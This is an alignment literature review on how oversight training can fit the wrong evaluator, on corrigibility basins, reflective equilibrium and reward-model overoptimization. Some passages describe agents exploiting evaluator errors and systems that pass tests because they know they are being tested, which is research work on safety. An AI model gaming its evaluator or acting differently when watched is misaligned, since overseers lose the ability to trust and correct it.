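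Wentworth (2020) worked out the argument in more detail in *Alignment By Default*. Knowledge of values helps only if the learner represents them in a form simple enough to point to. A simulation of every molecule in a person's body would contain that person's values, but nobody would know where in the simulation to find them.

Wentworth is hopeful because networks of various designs, trained on various data, turn out to have a single neuron or a simple combination of neurons that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a summary that keeps the information relevant to distant things and drops the rest. Knowing what trees are generally like helps predict a tree on the next hill, but knowing the exact position of the molecules in one trunk doesn't. A system with limited capacity can't track every detail, so it does well to use such summaries.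 "Human" is presumably a natural abstraction too, and Wentworth expects values to be one component of it, much as a branching pattern is one component of "tree".

Wentworth estimated about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction end up with a simple representation of human values and, if they do, only a 10 to 20% chance that training on human feedback then uses it. Multiplying the two gives 7 to 14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. Wentworth later became more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions, but remained less sure that values themselves are.

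The second estimate is low because an evaluator that models the process that produced the labels will also fit them, whatever they are. "What people want" and "what these raters approve of" are similar concepts, and representing both helps a language model predict human text. Wentworth hopes the labels will be good enough to point towards human values but too noisy for the learner to work out how the raters go wrong. Wentworth concedes that there may be no such level of noise.

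If pretraining does bias an evaluator towards human preferences, an oversight league with human overseers could easily push its evaluator away from them. Every round adds labels on outputs that an agent has optimised for approval. If the raters make consistent mistakes on those outputs, each round adds evidence for "what these raters approve of" over "human preferences". If they make no consistent mistakes, both concepts still fit the labels, and the pretraining bias determines which one the evaluator learns. The argument from pretraining is therefore strongest for an evaluator trained on a few carefully checked labels, and weakest for one retrained many times on doubtful ones.

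### Whether different models form the same concepts

If natural abstractions exist, networks with different designs and data should come to represent the world in similar ways. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that they do. A network turns each input into a list of numbers, and inputs with similar lists count as neighbours. To compare two networks, the researchers found each input's k nearest neighbours in both and calculated

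similarity = average share of the k neighbours that the two networks have in common.

Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks had more similar representations. Language models that were better at predicting text also had representations more like those of vision models, even though the language models were given only captions and the vision models only the pictures. Huh and colleagues proposed that all these models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, and that a larger network is more likely to be able to form the best one.

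The agreement is small in absolute terms. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared a vision model with a language model on the original set of 1,024 captioned pictures. With k = 10, the similarity was 0.135, or between one and two shared neighbours out of ten, compared with 0.01 by chance. When they drew the neighbours from a collection of 15 million, the similarity fell to 0.008. In a small collection, both models match a car with another car because nothing closer is available, but in a large one, the vision model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make. They conclude that the two kinds of model share broad categories but organise the details differently. Pairs of models of the same kind kept their agreement in the larger collections.

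Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found a different problem. Some popular measures give larger networks higher similarity scores even when their representations are unrelated. To correct for this, they estimated the effect by shuffling one network's inputs, so that, for example, its representation of a dog was compared with the other network's representation of a teapot. After the correction, measures of overall similarity mostly stopped rising with model size. The networks still matched in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them.

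The dispute continues. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction itself can remove the trend in overall similarity, and that the sharp fall in the large collection is at least partly because ten neighbours cover a shorter distance there. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the competing measures differ in both scale and what they compare. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports new support for the hypothesis from models that predict how a scene will change, within limits set by their architecture.

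Agreement on broad categories would not be enough for an evaluator, which must also distinguish true answers from convincing ones. That is a fine distinction, and the evidence for convergence is weakest for fine distinctions.

Models might also share a concept but make little use of it. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems, using a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The average similarity between models was 0.875 in the layers before a model settles on its answer and 0.274 in the later layers. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal state whether its answer would be right. When applied to other models, the classifier was correct 66% of the time, slightly better than the 62.9% from always guessing the more common outcome. But deleting this information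 from a model changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the test.

Even the similarity in the early layers may have little to do with learning. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 for similarity to one another, higher than the 0.612 for trained networks. Usama and Chang infer that much of the apparent convergence comes from shared architecture.

The models may also agree because they share data. Nearly all of them learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write, so they may be converging on a human record of the world. That would be a problem for a theory that models converge on reality itself, but it is less of a problem for an evaluator, which needs to learn a human concept anyway. But every model also learns neighbouring concepts from the same record, including what people praise, what they claim to value and what they find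 persuasive. We therefore can't infer from agreement among models which concept an evaluator has learned to use.

### Values that depend on the starting model

A more direct test is to give the same labels to learners with different pretraining. Christian and colleagues did this with reward models built on Llama and Gemma. In 2025, they had estimated that the choice of base model accounts for over a quarter of the variation in how differently reward models rank words. In their 2026 experiments, they traced where the difference starts and how long it lasts.

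To measure it before any preference training, they used the fact that one language model can be treated as a version of another that has trained on some reward. Apart from a scaling factor and a constant for each question, that reward is

implicit reward of a reply = log(probability under Llama / probability under Gemma).

A word that Llama gives four times as often as Gemma gets a score of log 4, or about 1.39. Christian and colleagues weighted these scores by how likely the two models are to use the word, because the raw ratio exaggerates differences on words that neither would say. They then asked for the greatest thing ever in one word and compared 21 pairs of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21. The gap generally widened as the models got larger, though one would expect it to narrow if larger models were converging on one set of values.

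Preference training narrowed the difference without reliably removing it. In one run on about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two reward models shrank for about the first third of training, then stayed roughly constant. In runs on another collection, the Llama and Gemma versions became close after around 100,000 comparisons, but reward models built on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both. Two reward models from another group showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, possibly because their training method deliberately preserves part of the original language model. Christian and colleagues note that Murthy and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in language models trained on feedback, where the gaps were largest at the start and did not fully close later.

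These results partly support the argument from pretraining. A reward model inherits values from its language model, and training on labels replaces them slowly. But different language models supply different values, so pretraining doesn't single out one evaluator. It may still greatly narrow the range of likely evaluators. Love and freedom are both reasonable answers, and a learner that picks either is far closer to human preferences than one that picks at random among everything the labels allow.

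### Whether adversarial training makes features more human

The training procedure also contributes to the bias, and some evidence suggests that adversarial training shifts it in a helpful direction. For image classifiers, this training uses alterations too small for people to care about, so it in effect teaches the classifier to ignore what people ignore. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues trained the same type of network with and without these alterations. They then altered one photograph until the network's internal description of it, taken from the layer just before the answer, matched its description of a second photograph. The altered photograph often still looked like the original when they used the ordinary network, but it came to resemble the second photograph when they used the adversarially trained one, even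 if the second photograph showed a kind of object missing from the training data.

Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) tested this idea on people in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a model's response at a chosen layer almost exactly matched its response to a natural picture. From that layer onwards, the model treats the result, which they call a model metamer, the same as the picture. If the model ignored the same differences between images as people do, people should recognise the metamer too.

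About 20 people in each experiment sorted such pictures into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from the early layers of all ten standard vision models. Their accuracy on metamers from the last layers, many of which looked like noise, was close to the 6% expected by chance. Two models that recognise spoken words gave the same result with sounds.

Adversarial training made the metamers of every vision model tested easier to recognise, but adding random changes of the same size to the training pictures did not. The improvement therefore depended on choosing examples that defeat the model, as supporters of an oversight league would hope. But metamers from the late layers were still harder to recognise than natural pictures, and among 25 adversarially trained models, Feather and colleagues found no significant correlation between resistance to attack and likeness to people. *MAME*,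 later work that uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, still takes large differences between models and human vision as its starting point.

It is unclear how far this applies to evaluators of text. Developers of image classifiers can specify in advance a set of changes that people ignore, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that classifiers' judgements match people's less closely when that set is too broad. An agent seeking a higher score from an evaluator may change anything in a letter, and nobody has a list of the changes that don't matter to people.

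How well people recognised a model's metamers closely tracked how well other models recognised them. Much of what separates a model from people therefore seems to be specific to that model, so comparing models could reveal these errors.

### Asking people where evaluators disagree

Developers can train several evaluators that fit the same labels, look for outputs on which the evaluators disagree, and ask people about those outputs. That way they don't have to accept whichever evaluator the bias favours.

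Simply training several evaluators separately is not enough, because each one tends to pick up the same easy feature. Lee and colleagues instead train them to differ. Their classifier has a shared network with two or more "heads", each of which gives its own answer. The heads learn from the labelled examples as usual, and they also see a second set of examples without labels, in which the easy and the intended feature come apart. On that second set, training reduces the mutual information between the heads, a measure of how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

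mutual information = the sum, over all pairs of answers a and b, of P(a, b) × log[P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

A head that always contradicts another is using the same feature in reverse, so the simpler approach of rewarding opposite verdicts would not give the heads separate criteria. An evaluator and its mirror image have the highest mutual information possible. "Accept if correct" and "accept if sourced" are separate criteria, and their mutual information is zero when the eight kinds of answer are equally common. Each accepts half of the answers, and both accept the same quarter, which is exactly the overlap chance would give. A further term in the loss can stop a head from giving the same verdict on every answer.

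The developers then pick the unlabelled examples on which the heads differ most, have people label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues tried this on photographs of birds. In the training pictures, every water bird had water behind it and every land bird had land. They measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background for which the classifier was least accurate.

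| Method, with two heads or two models | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Two models trained separately | 34.8% |
| Two models trained separately, the better one chosen with extra labels | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to differ, the better one chosen with extra labels | 82.4% |

The extra labels were nearly useless when both models had learned to look at the background, because neither was worth choosing. When the heads differed, very few labels were enough. Lee and colleagues' method did better with four labels than two other methods did with 128, and it needed only one in the test with digits and photographs. It was less effective on a collection of celebrity faces, where accuracy for the hardest group was only 55%.

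Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, looked for disagreements by creating them. They took two existing classifiers, A and B, and adjusted a picture of random noise until A was confident that it showed, say, a 7 and B was confident that it showed a 3. The score they tried to raise was the smallest of four numbers:

- A's probability that the picture contains a 7
- 1 minus A's probability that it contains a 3
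- B's probability that it contains a 3
- 1 minus B's probability that it contains a 7

If the four values are 0.9, 0.95, 0.8 and 0.9, the score is the lowest, 0.8. Golan and colleagues kept pictures that scored at least 0.75. A person can't agree with both classifiers about such a picture, so every response counts against at least one of them. Nobody therefore needs to know the right answer until the search is over.

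Thirty people judged 720 such pictures, made from nine digit classifiers, along with 100 ordinary digits. Overall, the best match to their answers came from a classifier that had learned what each digit looks like as well as how to tell digits apart. Several others matched people better on the ordinary digits alone, so a standard test would have ranked a different classifier first. One adversarially trained classifier came fourth of the nine, and the other was in the group that did significantly worse. In a second experiment, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, the two adversarially trained classifiers came just behind the best. In both experiments, no model predicted people's answers as well as other people did.

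Labelling outputs on which fitting evaluators disagree is a better way to choose among them than labelling the outputs an agent submits. When two fitting evaluators disagree about an output, either label rules one of them out. An agent that seeks approval submits only outputs that the current evaluator accepts, and if an output is good, its label leaves that evaluator in place. Outputs chosen for disagreement can also include ones that the current evaluator rejects. Labels on these would correct the strict evaluator in the eight-answer example, which an agent's counterexamples can't do. In that example, 32 evaluators fit the first labels. Half of them accept and half reject each of the five unlabelled kinds of answer, so each new label halves the number left, and five labels leave only the intended evaluator.

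Bukharin and colleagues' attack also looked for cases where two reward models disagreed, but it automatically treated the second model as correct. Asking people which model is right removes that assumption but takes their time.

The method can't identify an error that all the evaluators share. Training them to differ makes shared errors less likely, but only for features that vary independently in the unlabelled examples. If no picture shows a cow in a desert, training doesn't force one head to rely on the cow and another on the grass. Developers face the same difficulty with future agents, whose outputs they don't yet have. Real outputs also differ in many ways, so a handful of heads may learn to differ on unimportant features, such as font or spelling, while all of them still mistake fluency for truth.

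Some inputs on which evaluators disagree are not useful to ask people about. When Golan and colleagues generated pictures on which ordinary classifiers disagreed, many of the pictures meant nothing to people. The responses counted against both classifiers without showing which was closer to human judgement. Evaluators of text might likewise disagree most about gibberish. Developers could instead collect an agent's outputs, including those the evaluator scored low, and use their labels on the ones the evaluators disagree about, so that people would at least be judging things an agent actually writes.

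The most serious failure comes from the raters' answers. Where "what people want" and "what these raters approve of" differ, the raters' label rules out the intended evaluator, as in the case of the guarded diamond. A well-chosen question makes this worse because it is about exactly the case that the raters get wrong.

Lee and colleagues describe another way to choose, without new labels, by showing people what each head relies on. In the test with joined pictures, a heat map of a single training example showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the photograph. An overseer who can't tell whether a dose is correct might still object to an evaluator whose score doesn't depend on the dose. What a head relied on was easy to see in a picture with two separate halves, but it would be much harder to show for an evaluator that reads a whole letter and returns one number.

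## Whether the process and human values have a single end point

Adam worried that an oversight league might have many end points, all consistent with the first examples. Developers can partly check this by starting the league from different examples and comparing the resulting evaluators. But the objection also depends on there being one evaluator that people want. If careful reflection could lead people to several sets of values, there would be no single right evaluator for any training process to find.

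### Stability and basins of attraction

Bricman borrows two ideas from the theory of dynamical systems, which describes how things change over time under fixed rules. A state is stable if a small push doesn't make the system leave it for good. The Earth's orbit is stable against a tiny asteroid, but a pencil balanced on its tip falls over in the slightest gust. An attractor is a state that the system moves towards, and its basin of attraction is the set of all starting points that lead to it. Bricman stretches the usual definition of stability a little and calls a training process stable if all plausible starting points lie in one basin. In a stable oversight league, the exact choice of good examples would hardly affect the final evaluator.

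A process is structurally stable if small changes to its rules, rather than to its starting point, leave its behaviour much the same. In a league, the rules include how often the evaluator trains against past agents and how strongly a penalty holds it back. Bricman knew of no leagues with varied rules to compare. The one-number contest that Mescheder and colleagues analysed is structurally unstable, because its players circle forever without a penalty but settle with even a tiny one.

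A simple equation illustrates both ideas. Suppose a number x describes how an evaluator of hospital letters judges letters that can't both inform and reassure the patient. At x = 1 it favours informing, and at x = −1 it favours reassuring. Retraining changes x as follows:

rate of change of x = x − x³ + c,

where c stands for some feature of the rules, such as the wording of the overseer's instructions. If c is 0, every start above 0 leads to 1 and every start below 0 leads to −1. There are two basins, so the process isn't stable in Bricman's sense. An evaluator that starts at −0.05 ends up favouring reassurance, though a slight change in its first examples could have sent it the other way.

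If c is 0.1, the boundary between the basins moves to about −0.1, and the same evaluator ends up favouring information. If c is 0.5, the reassuring end point disappears and every start leads to about 1.19. If c is −0.5, every start leads to about −1.19. The process is equally stable in these last two cases, but the rules determine the result, whatever patients prefer.

### Running the resampling test

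Bricman proposed measuring a league's stability with bootstrapping, a standard statistical method. Developers with 500 good letters draw 500 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some letters come up several times, and on average about 37% don't come up at all. The developers run the whole league from this sample, then repeat this with new samples and measure how much the final evaluators differ. If only three of the original letters report a grave result, about one sample in 20 will contain none of them, so the developers can see whether the outcome depends on those three.

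The developers then need a measure of difference. Bricman mentions the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions. If one evaluator gives a letter a probability p of being good and another gives it q, the divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

This measure is 0 when the evaluators agree, 0.23 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.6, and 1.76 when p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. The developers could average it over a set of new letters.

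An average can hide rare letters on which the evaluators disagree completely. Bricman therefore suggested giving two models the same input and adjusting it until their outputs differ as much as possible, much as Golan and colleagues did to make their controversial pictures. Bricman also hoped that methods from provable robustness could put an upper limit on the difference for any input, but described these ideas as very rough.

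The result would be hard to interpret on its own, because evaluators can differ even when they learn from identical examples, as Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models did. Developers would therefore need to repeat the league with the same examples and different random seeds to see how much of the spread comes from the examples. They should also measure the spread before the agent starts training. If pressure from the agent draws evaluators towards one end point, the spread should shrink from round to round.

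A wide spread could still be useful. If evaluators diverge whenever a certain kind of letter is missing from the sample, the sample should include more examples of that kind, prepared more carefully. Bricman suggested concentrating human effort on these sensitive parts of the starting data.

Bricman's proposal included no results. Eisenstein and colleagues varied the random seed, and Christian and colleagues varied the language model on which the evaluator was built, but neither group tested a contest between an evaluator and an agent. Wolf and colleagues ran four rounds of such a contest with several seeds. They compared their reward models with a gold evaluator, which is more informative than comparing them with one another because it measures error as well as spread.

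Resampling can only reuse the examples that people supplied. If every original letter both informs and reassures, so does every letter in every sample. The learner's bias might then lead every run to accept misleading reassurance, and the test would show perfect stability.

### What agreement between runs would mean

Bricman thought that a league that reaches the same place from many starting points is slightly more likely to have reached human values. The argument relies on the Anna Karenina principle, named after the opening of Tolstoy's novel, which says that happy families are all alike but each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. Human values seem fairly stable. Western and Eastern cultures are unlikely to swap ideologies within a decade, and a country whose opinions shift slightly will probably return to its mainstream ideals. Bricman argued that distorted versions of human values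 would be incompatible with one another and so wouldn't form a large basin together.

Agreement between a league's runs makes it more likely that the league leads to the intended evaluator. How much more likely depends on how often the runs of an unintended league agree with each other. Suppose developers think there is a 20% chance that their league leads to the intended evaluator, and that its runs would agree 80% of the time if it does. If the runs of an unintended league would agree only 10% of the time, agreement would raise the 20% chance to 67%. If they would agree 60% of the time, agreement would raise the chance only to 25%.

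The experiments suggest that separate training runs often develop the same distortions. Eisenstein and colleagues' reward models all came to favour lists, whatever their seeds. Overseers can also push every run towards the same error. In the eight-answer example, the overseer who missed errors in sourced, polished answers would lead a lenient evaluator to accept those answers, whichever good examples it started with. What these raters approve of is a single coherent target, so training can converge on it, rather than on human values, from many starting points.

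The evidence from cultures is also ambiguous. Two cultures that keep different ideologies for a long time may each be stable, but that looks more like two end points than one.

Bricman warned that a process that always leads to the same kind of evaluator may not lead to a good one. Developers who trust the majority of runs would all make the same mistake if the majority were wrong. Stability could also lock in values. People sometimes change their minds about what matters and want to remain free to do so, but a very stable league might keep returning to the evaluator it would have produced before the change.

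### Corrigibility as an attractor

Paul Christiano, who helped devise the guarded diamond example, had earlier given a different reason to expect convergence. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he calls an AI system corrigible if it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. He argues that corrigible systems tend to become more corrigible over time, so developers only have to make a system corrigible enough for this to start.

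Christiano's argument concerns AI systems that help design their successors. Most agents would want successors that share their own preferences, so any distortion in those preferences would persist. A corrigible agent instead wants successors that share the overseer's preferences. Even if it knows these only roughly, it can know that the overseer would prefer a better approximation to a worse one. Christiano compares the result to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where small missteps correct themselves, rather than along a balance beam.

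As a hypothetical example, suppose each version of a system corrects half of the error it inherits and adds 2 points of new error. An initial error of 20 then falls to 12, 8 and 6, and approaches 4. If no version corrects anything, the error rises to 22, 24 and 26. The argument therefore requires each version to keep correcting the error it inherits, and even then some error remains in this example.

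Starting the process may not take much knowledge of human values. Christiano thinks even a crude model of people can predict that they want a robot to turn off when they press the off button, and that they don't want it to lie to them. If near-term systems can make such predictions, more capable ones should be able to too.

Christiano also describes ways the argument could fail. A system might defer to people only because it shares their long-term goals and finds deference useful. A slight difference in goals would then turn it against them. Some small changes could also make a system stop being corrigible, so developers have to choose a design in which the likely errors are harmless. Most of the argument about predicting what people want covers situations like those in training. For reliability in other situations, Christiano considers adversarial training the most plausible solution. The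 claim about corrigibility thus partly assumes that adversarial training works, so it can't be independent evidence that adversarial training finds the right evaluator.

The argument also doesn't carry over easily to an oversight league. It requires a system that tries to get its own errors corrected, but a league's agent earns reward by exploiting the evaluator's errors. A corrigible agent would point out an error, whereas the league's developers learn about one from the agent's output only if someone recognises that output as bad.

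Roger Dearnaley extended the claim beyond systems designed to be corrigible in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024). People build things for a purpose, so an AI system whose goals differ from what its makers want has a design flaw. According to Dearnaley, a capable system that already cares roughly about what people want could work this out and would help them fix the flaw. A follow-up, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (2024), divides the reasoning into 23 steps and sets out three requirements:

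- The system must be willing to change its own goals.
- It must care about what people want when it changes them.
- The changes must bring it closer to human values overall, without taking it out of the basin on the way.

The willingness to change is unusual, because a consistent set of goals always ranks above any alternative when judged by its own standards. The system would therefore reject a proposed change if it judged by its current goals and accept it if it judged by the proposed ones. Neither answer is informative, so Dearnaley argues that the system should research which set is closer to what people want.

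Dearnaley places part of the basin's edge at a certain level of self-interest, a trait that a language model may pick up from human writing. Below that level, the system's concern for people's wishes outweighs its self-interest, and it agrees to become less selfish. Above it, the system may accept that its selfishness is a flaw and keep it anyway.

Dearnaley thinks the basin is fairly large, because the argument uses only a few obvious facts, and that developers would have to make a very bad mistake to miss it. A commenter asked whether very bad mistakes might be normal on a first attempt at anything. Dearnaley's evidence is conversations with GPT-4, which knew most of the argument. The first essay suggests that GPT-4 was already inside the basin, but the second puts it close and perhaps not quite inside. A model's ability to explain why an AI system should accept correction is weak evidence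 that the model would accept it. The system must also care about what people want, which is a harder requirement, and Dearnaley acknowledges that it must already be roughly aligned to do so.

### Objections to the basin

Wei Dai questioned whether a basin of attraction around corrigibility is enough in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). The overseers may have a distorted idea of what they value. They may give too much weight to a current ideology, refuse to hear arguments against their moral beliefs, or try new experiences without realising how these will change them. An AI system that faithfully helps such people will help them pursue the distorted version. For people and AI together to reach the right values, there must also be a basin around human values. But if there is one, other approaches could benefit from it too, and corrigibility loses some of its advantage.

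A commenter on Dai's post replied that corrigibility mainly helps avoid locking in wrong preferences, since people can still change their minds later. Dai answered that people who don't want to hear counterarguments could lock in their preferences even with a corrigible AI. Another commenter guessed that the basin is wide in some directions and narrow in others. People can more easily be wrong about a particular value than about broad principles of reasoning, so a system with good enough principles might correct its mistakes faster than it makes new ones.

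Jeremy Gillen's objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025) applies more directly to adversarial training. In practice, engineers move a system towards the bottom of the basin by testing it, noticing problems and fixing them. Gillen compares them to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but must deliver a ship that will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. The shipbuilders will soon fix the leaks and the poor handling. After that, they will learn nothing more from the lake and will need a theory of how the ocean differs from it.

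A person can follow a habit that pleases their parents until they examine it and find they don't agree with it. An AI system that has spent a long time doing research, improving itself and thinking about its goals may similarly differ from the version that was tested. Gillen expects some of an AI system's good behaviour to be like that habit, and expects the tests not to distinguish it from good behaviour that lasts. In a reply to a comment, Gillen called this an underspecification argument. It is close to Adam's objection, but it concerns designs that pass every test rather than evaluators that fit every label.

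One answer is to continue adversarial training slowly while the system changes, so that developers catch each problem as it appears. Gillen doubts this would help much, because a system that knows it is being tested can pass, and training on examples of bad behaviour may remove the visible signs but leave the cause. A commenter suggested that the system might notice a problem while it still wants to report it. Gillen agreed that this could happen when a change is gradual, but expected most changes of this kind to be sudden.

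Gillen concludes that developing advanced AI in this way is almost certain to fail, which is a much stronger claim than the argument supports. The argument rests on a list of possible hidden flaws that Gillen drew up by thinking about how minds might work, and Gillen admits that looking for flaws this way can exaggerate the risk. The argument does support the more modest conclusion that when testing stops finding problems, the system may have reached the bottom of the basin, or the tests may have stopped being informative.

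### Whether reflection leads to one set of values

Even a perfectly stable league needs a target to converge on. People's present preferences are a poor target because they contain mistakes and contradictions. For example, someone who reaches for a glass of petrol, thinking it is gin, doesn't want to drink petrol. A natural remedy is to aim for what people would want after correcting such errors.

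Philosophers often describe the result of this correction as a reflective equilibrium, a term John Rawls made popular in 1971. People compare their judgements about particular cases with their general principles and revise whichever seems less secure, until the two fit together and no further revision seems necessary. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of Giovanni, who believes three things:

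- It is wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is acceptable to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally relevant difference between the two cases.

These beliefs can't all be true, but Giovanni can make the rest consistent by giving up any one of them. Carlsmith's Giovanni would give up the third. Someone who cares more about simple principles might give up the second and start donating. Both would start from the same beliefs and reach a consistent position, but they would live by different rules.

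Yudkowsky proposed applying reflection to humanity as a whole in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). The aim is to find what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes agree. In a later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky describes combining the possible reflective equilibria of the whole human species and looking for what has the most coherent support among them. He therefore allows for many equilibria and hopes that they overlap enough.

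Knowing more can change people's goals as well as how they pursue them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt well and become chief with a computer scientist who wonders about the long-run behaviour of a mathematical game. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the scientist knows, he might come to care about the game, but it isn't obvious that his new interests are what he wanted all along.

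Carlsmith examines the view that what is valuable for a person is whatever an idealised version of that person would value. People's wishes, habits and beliefs are tangled together, so idealising someone is not just a matter of adding knowledge to a fixed list of goals. The idealisation is supposed to produce the list, which leaves no independent answer to check the procedure against. People who believe in moral facts that don't depend on anyone's attitudes will reject this view, and for them there may be a single right answer. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose an idealisation procedure.

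| Choice of procedure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Give the person all the relevant facts | Facts don't settle conflicts between values, and the order of learning may affect the result |
| Use the procedure the person favours now | The person may be undecided, or may favour a procedure that entrenches a mistake |
| Use the procedure an idealised version would favour | This is circular, because one must first choose how to idealise the person |

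The problem with full information arises in everyday cases. Suppose a novel turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehood or logical error. Its readers think it opened their eyes, but altruists who haven't read it regard it as brainwashing. Full information would include the novel, and no neutral standard determines which group is right. People might also find it hard to recognise their idealised selves. Carlsmith imagines a future self with a galaxy-sized brain who wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light and can't explain why to the present Carlsmith. The alternative is a world of happy puppies, which the present Carlsmith can at least understand.

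Carlsmith argues that requiring a person to endorse the procedure that changed them is too weak a test, because someone brainwashed into maximising paperclips may well be grateful for the brainwashing. Similarly, many different evaluators could be end points of adversarial training.

Carlsmith finds no natural place to stop adding copies, time and checks. If ten copies of a person can think for a thousand years, a hundred could think for a billion years, with more copies to check each step.

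This makes the resampling test harder to interpret for an oversight league. If reasonable people could reach several equilibria, differences among the final evaluators might reflect unsettled human values instead of a fault in the training. If a league always gave the same result, the training might have imposed an answer to a question that people had left open.

### When several end points are acceptable

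Carlsmith replies that the various procedures might converge, so that people end up with similar values whatever they read first, though nobody knows whether they would. He also suggests that convergence may not be necessary, since vague concepts are often good enough. Some people are bald even though nobody can say exactly how many hairs make the difference. Similarly, few of a person's possible idealised selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. If nearly all of these selves would make better choices than the person would today, the person could reasonably defer to any of them.

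In the eight-answer example, suppose one reasonable idealisation of the users accepts every correct answer and another accepts only those with a source. They disagree only about the two kinds of answer that are correct but unsourced. Both reject incorrect answers, so "accept if sourced" is wrong under both. Adam's objection is then easier to meet, because the league can end at either of two evaluators. It must still avoid all other evaluators, and the labels alone may not ensure that.

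Dearnaley makes the related point that a system can often tell which of two sets of goals is better, even if no perfect set exists. A hospital letter with the right dose is better than one with the wrong dose on any reasonable view of what patients want. Developers can correct such errors without first deciding how much a letter should reassure patients. Dearnaley concedes that the system could later reach a point where reasonable directions for improvement diverge, and that it would then be stuck unless people could resolve the ambiguity.

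These replies work best for familiar decisions. Somebody still has to decide which idealisations are reasonable, which is itself a value judgement. People who agree about doses and sources may disagree widely about choices that only very capable AI would make possible, such as that between the puppies and the patterns of light. An evaluator scores those cases too. Where reasonable idealisations conflict, developers could have the evaluator flag the conflict and leave the decision to people, which would also reduce the risk of locking values in.

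However, the AI may have changed the people who make those later decisions. A commenter on Dai's post points out that a corrigible system learns from people who grew up in a society it helped to build. The commenter argues that it would be astonishing if this process had only one stable outcome over several generations. People could approve of every step and still arrive somewhere that most people today would reject. Their approval alone would not show whether that outcome was wiser than we can understand or whether they had lost the ability to object.

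## How accurate the evaluator needs to be

Many evaluators fit the same examples, but this matters less if a nearly right evaluator is good enough, because training then only has to produce one close to the intended evaluator. Whether a nearly right evaluator is good enough depends on how hard the agent searches for high scores. The same evaluator can improve an agent's results when the agent picks the best of 100 letters and ruin them when it picks the best of 1,000.

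### Picking the highest score

Suppose several hospital letters each deserve a score of 5, but the evaluator gives each one a 4 or a 6 with equal probability. Its errors average out to zero, so an agent that writes a single letter gets the right score on average. If the agent writes two letters and submits the one with the higher score, at least one gets a 6 three times out of four, so the average winning score is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5. With five letters it is 5.94. The score rises even though the letters are no better, because picking the highest score favours letters that the evaluator overrates.

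When letters differ in quality, a high score reflects some quality and some error. Let X be a letter's true quality and Z the evaluator's error, and suppose the two are independent and follow normal distributions with an average of zero. Then

expected quality of a letter with score s = s × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of any score is real. Measured in standard deviations of quality, the best-scored of 100 letters then has an average score of 3.5 and an average quality of 1.8. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between score and quality grows, but quality still rises, so a harder search does no harm.

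A few large errors can reverse this. Suppose the evaluator scores 999 of 1,000 letters exactly right but gives a 10 to the remaining one, whose true quality is −5.

| Letters compared | Chance of picking a misjudged letter | Average score of the pick | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −2.0 |

This evaluator is right 99.9% of the time. That is accurate enough for an agent that compares 100 letters, but an agent that compares 1,000 would do better picking one at random.

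### How true quality rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Their gold evaluator, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of these pairs to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized an agent against each smaller model, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning.

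They measured how far the agent had moved from its starting behaviour by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its old and new answers. For best-of-n selection, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these formulas fitted the gold evaluator's score:

best-of-n selection: score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: score = d(α − β log d).

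α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Under best-of-n selection, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Halving β doubles the peak quality and lets the agent move four times as far, in KL divergence, before quality starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

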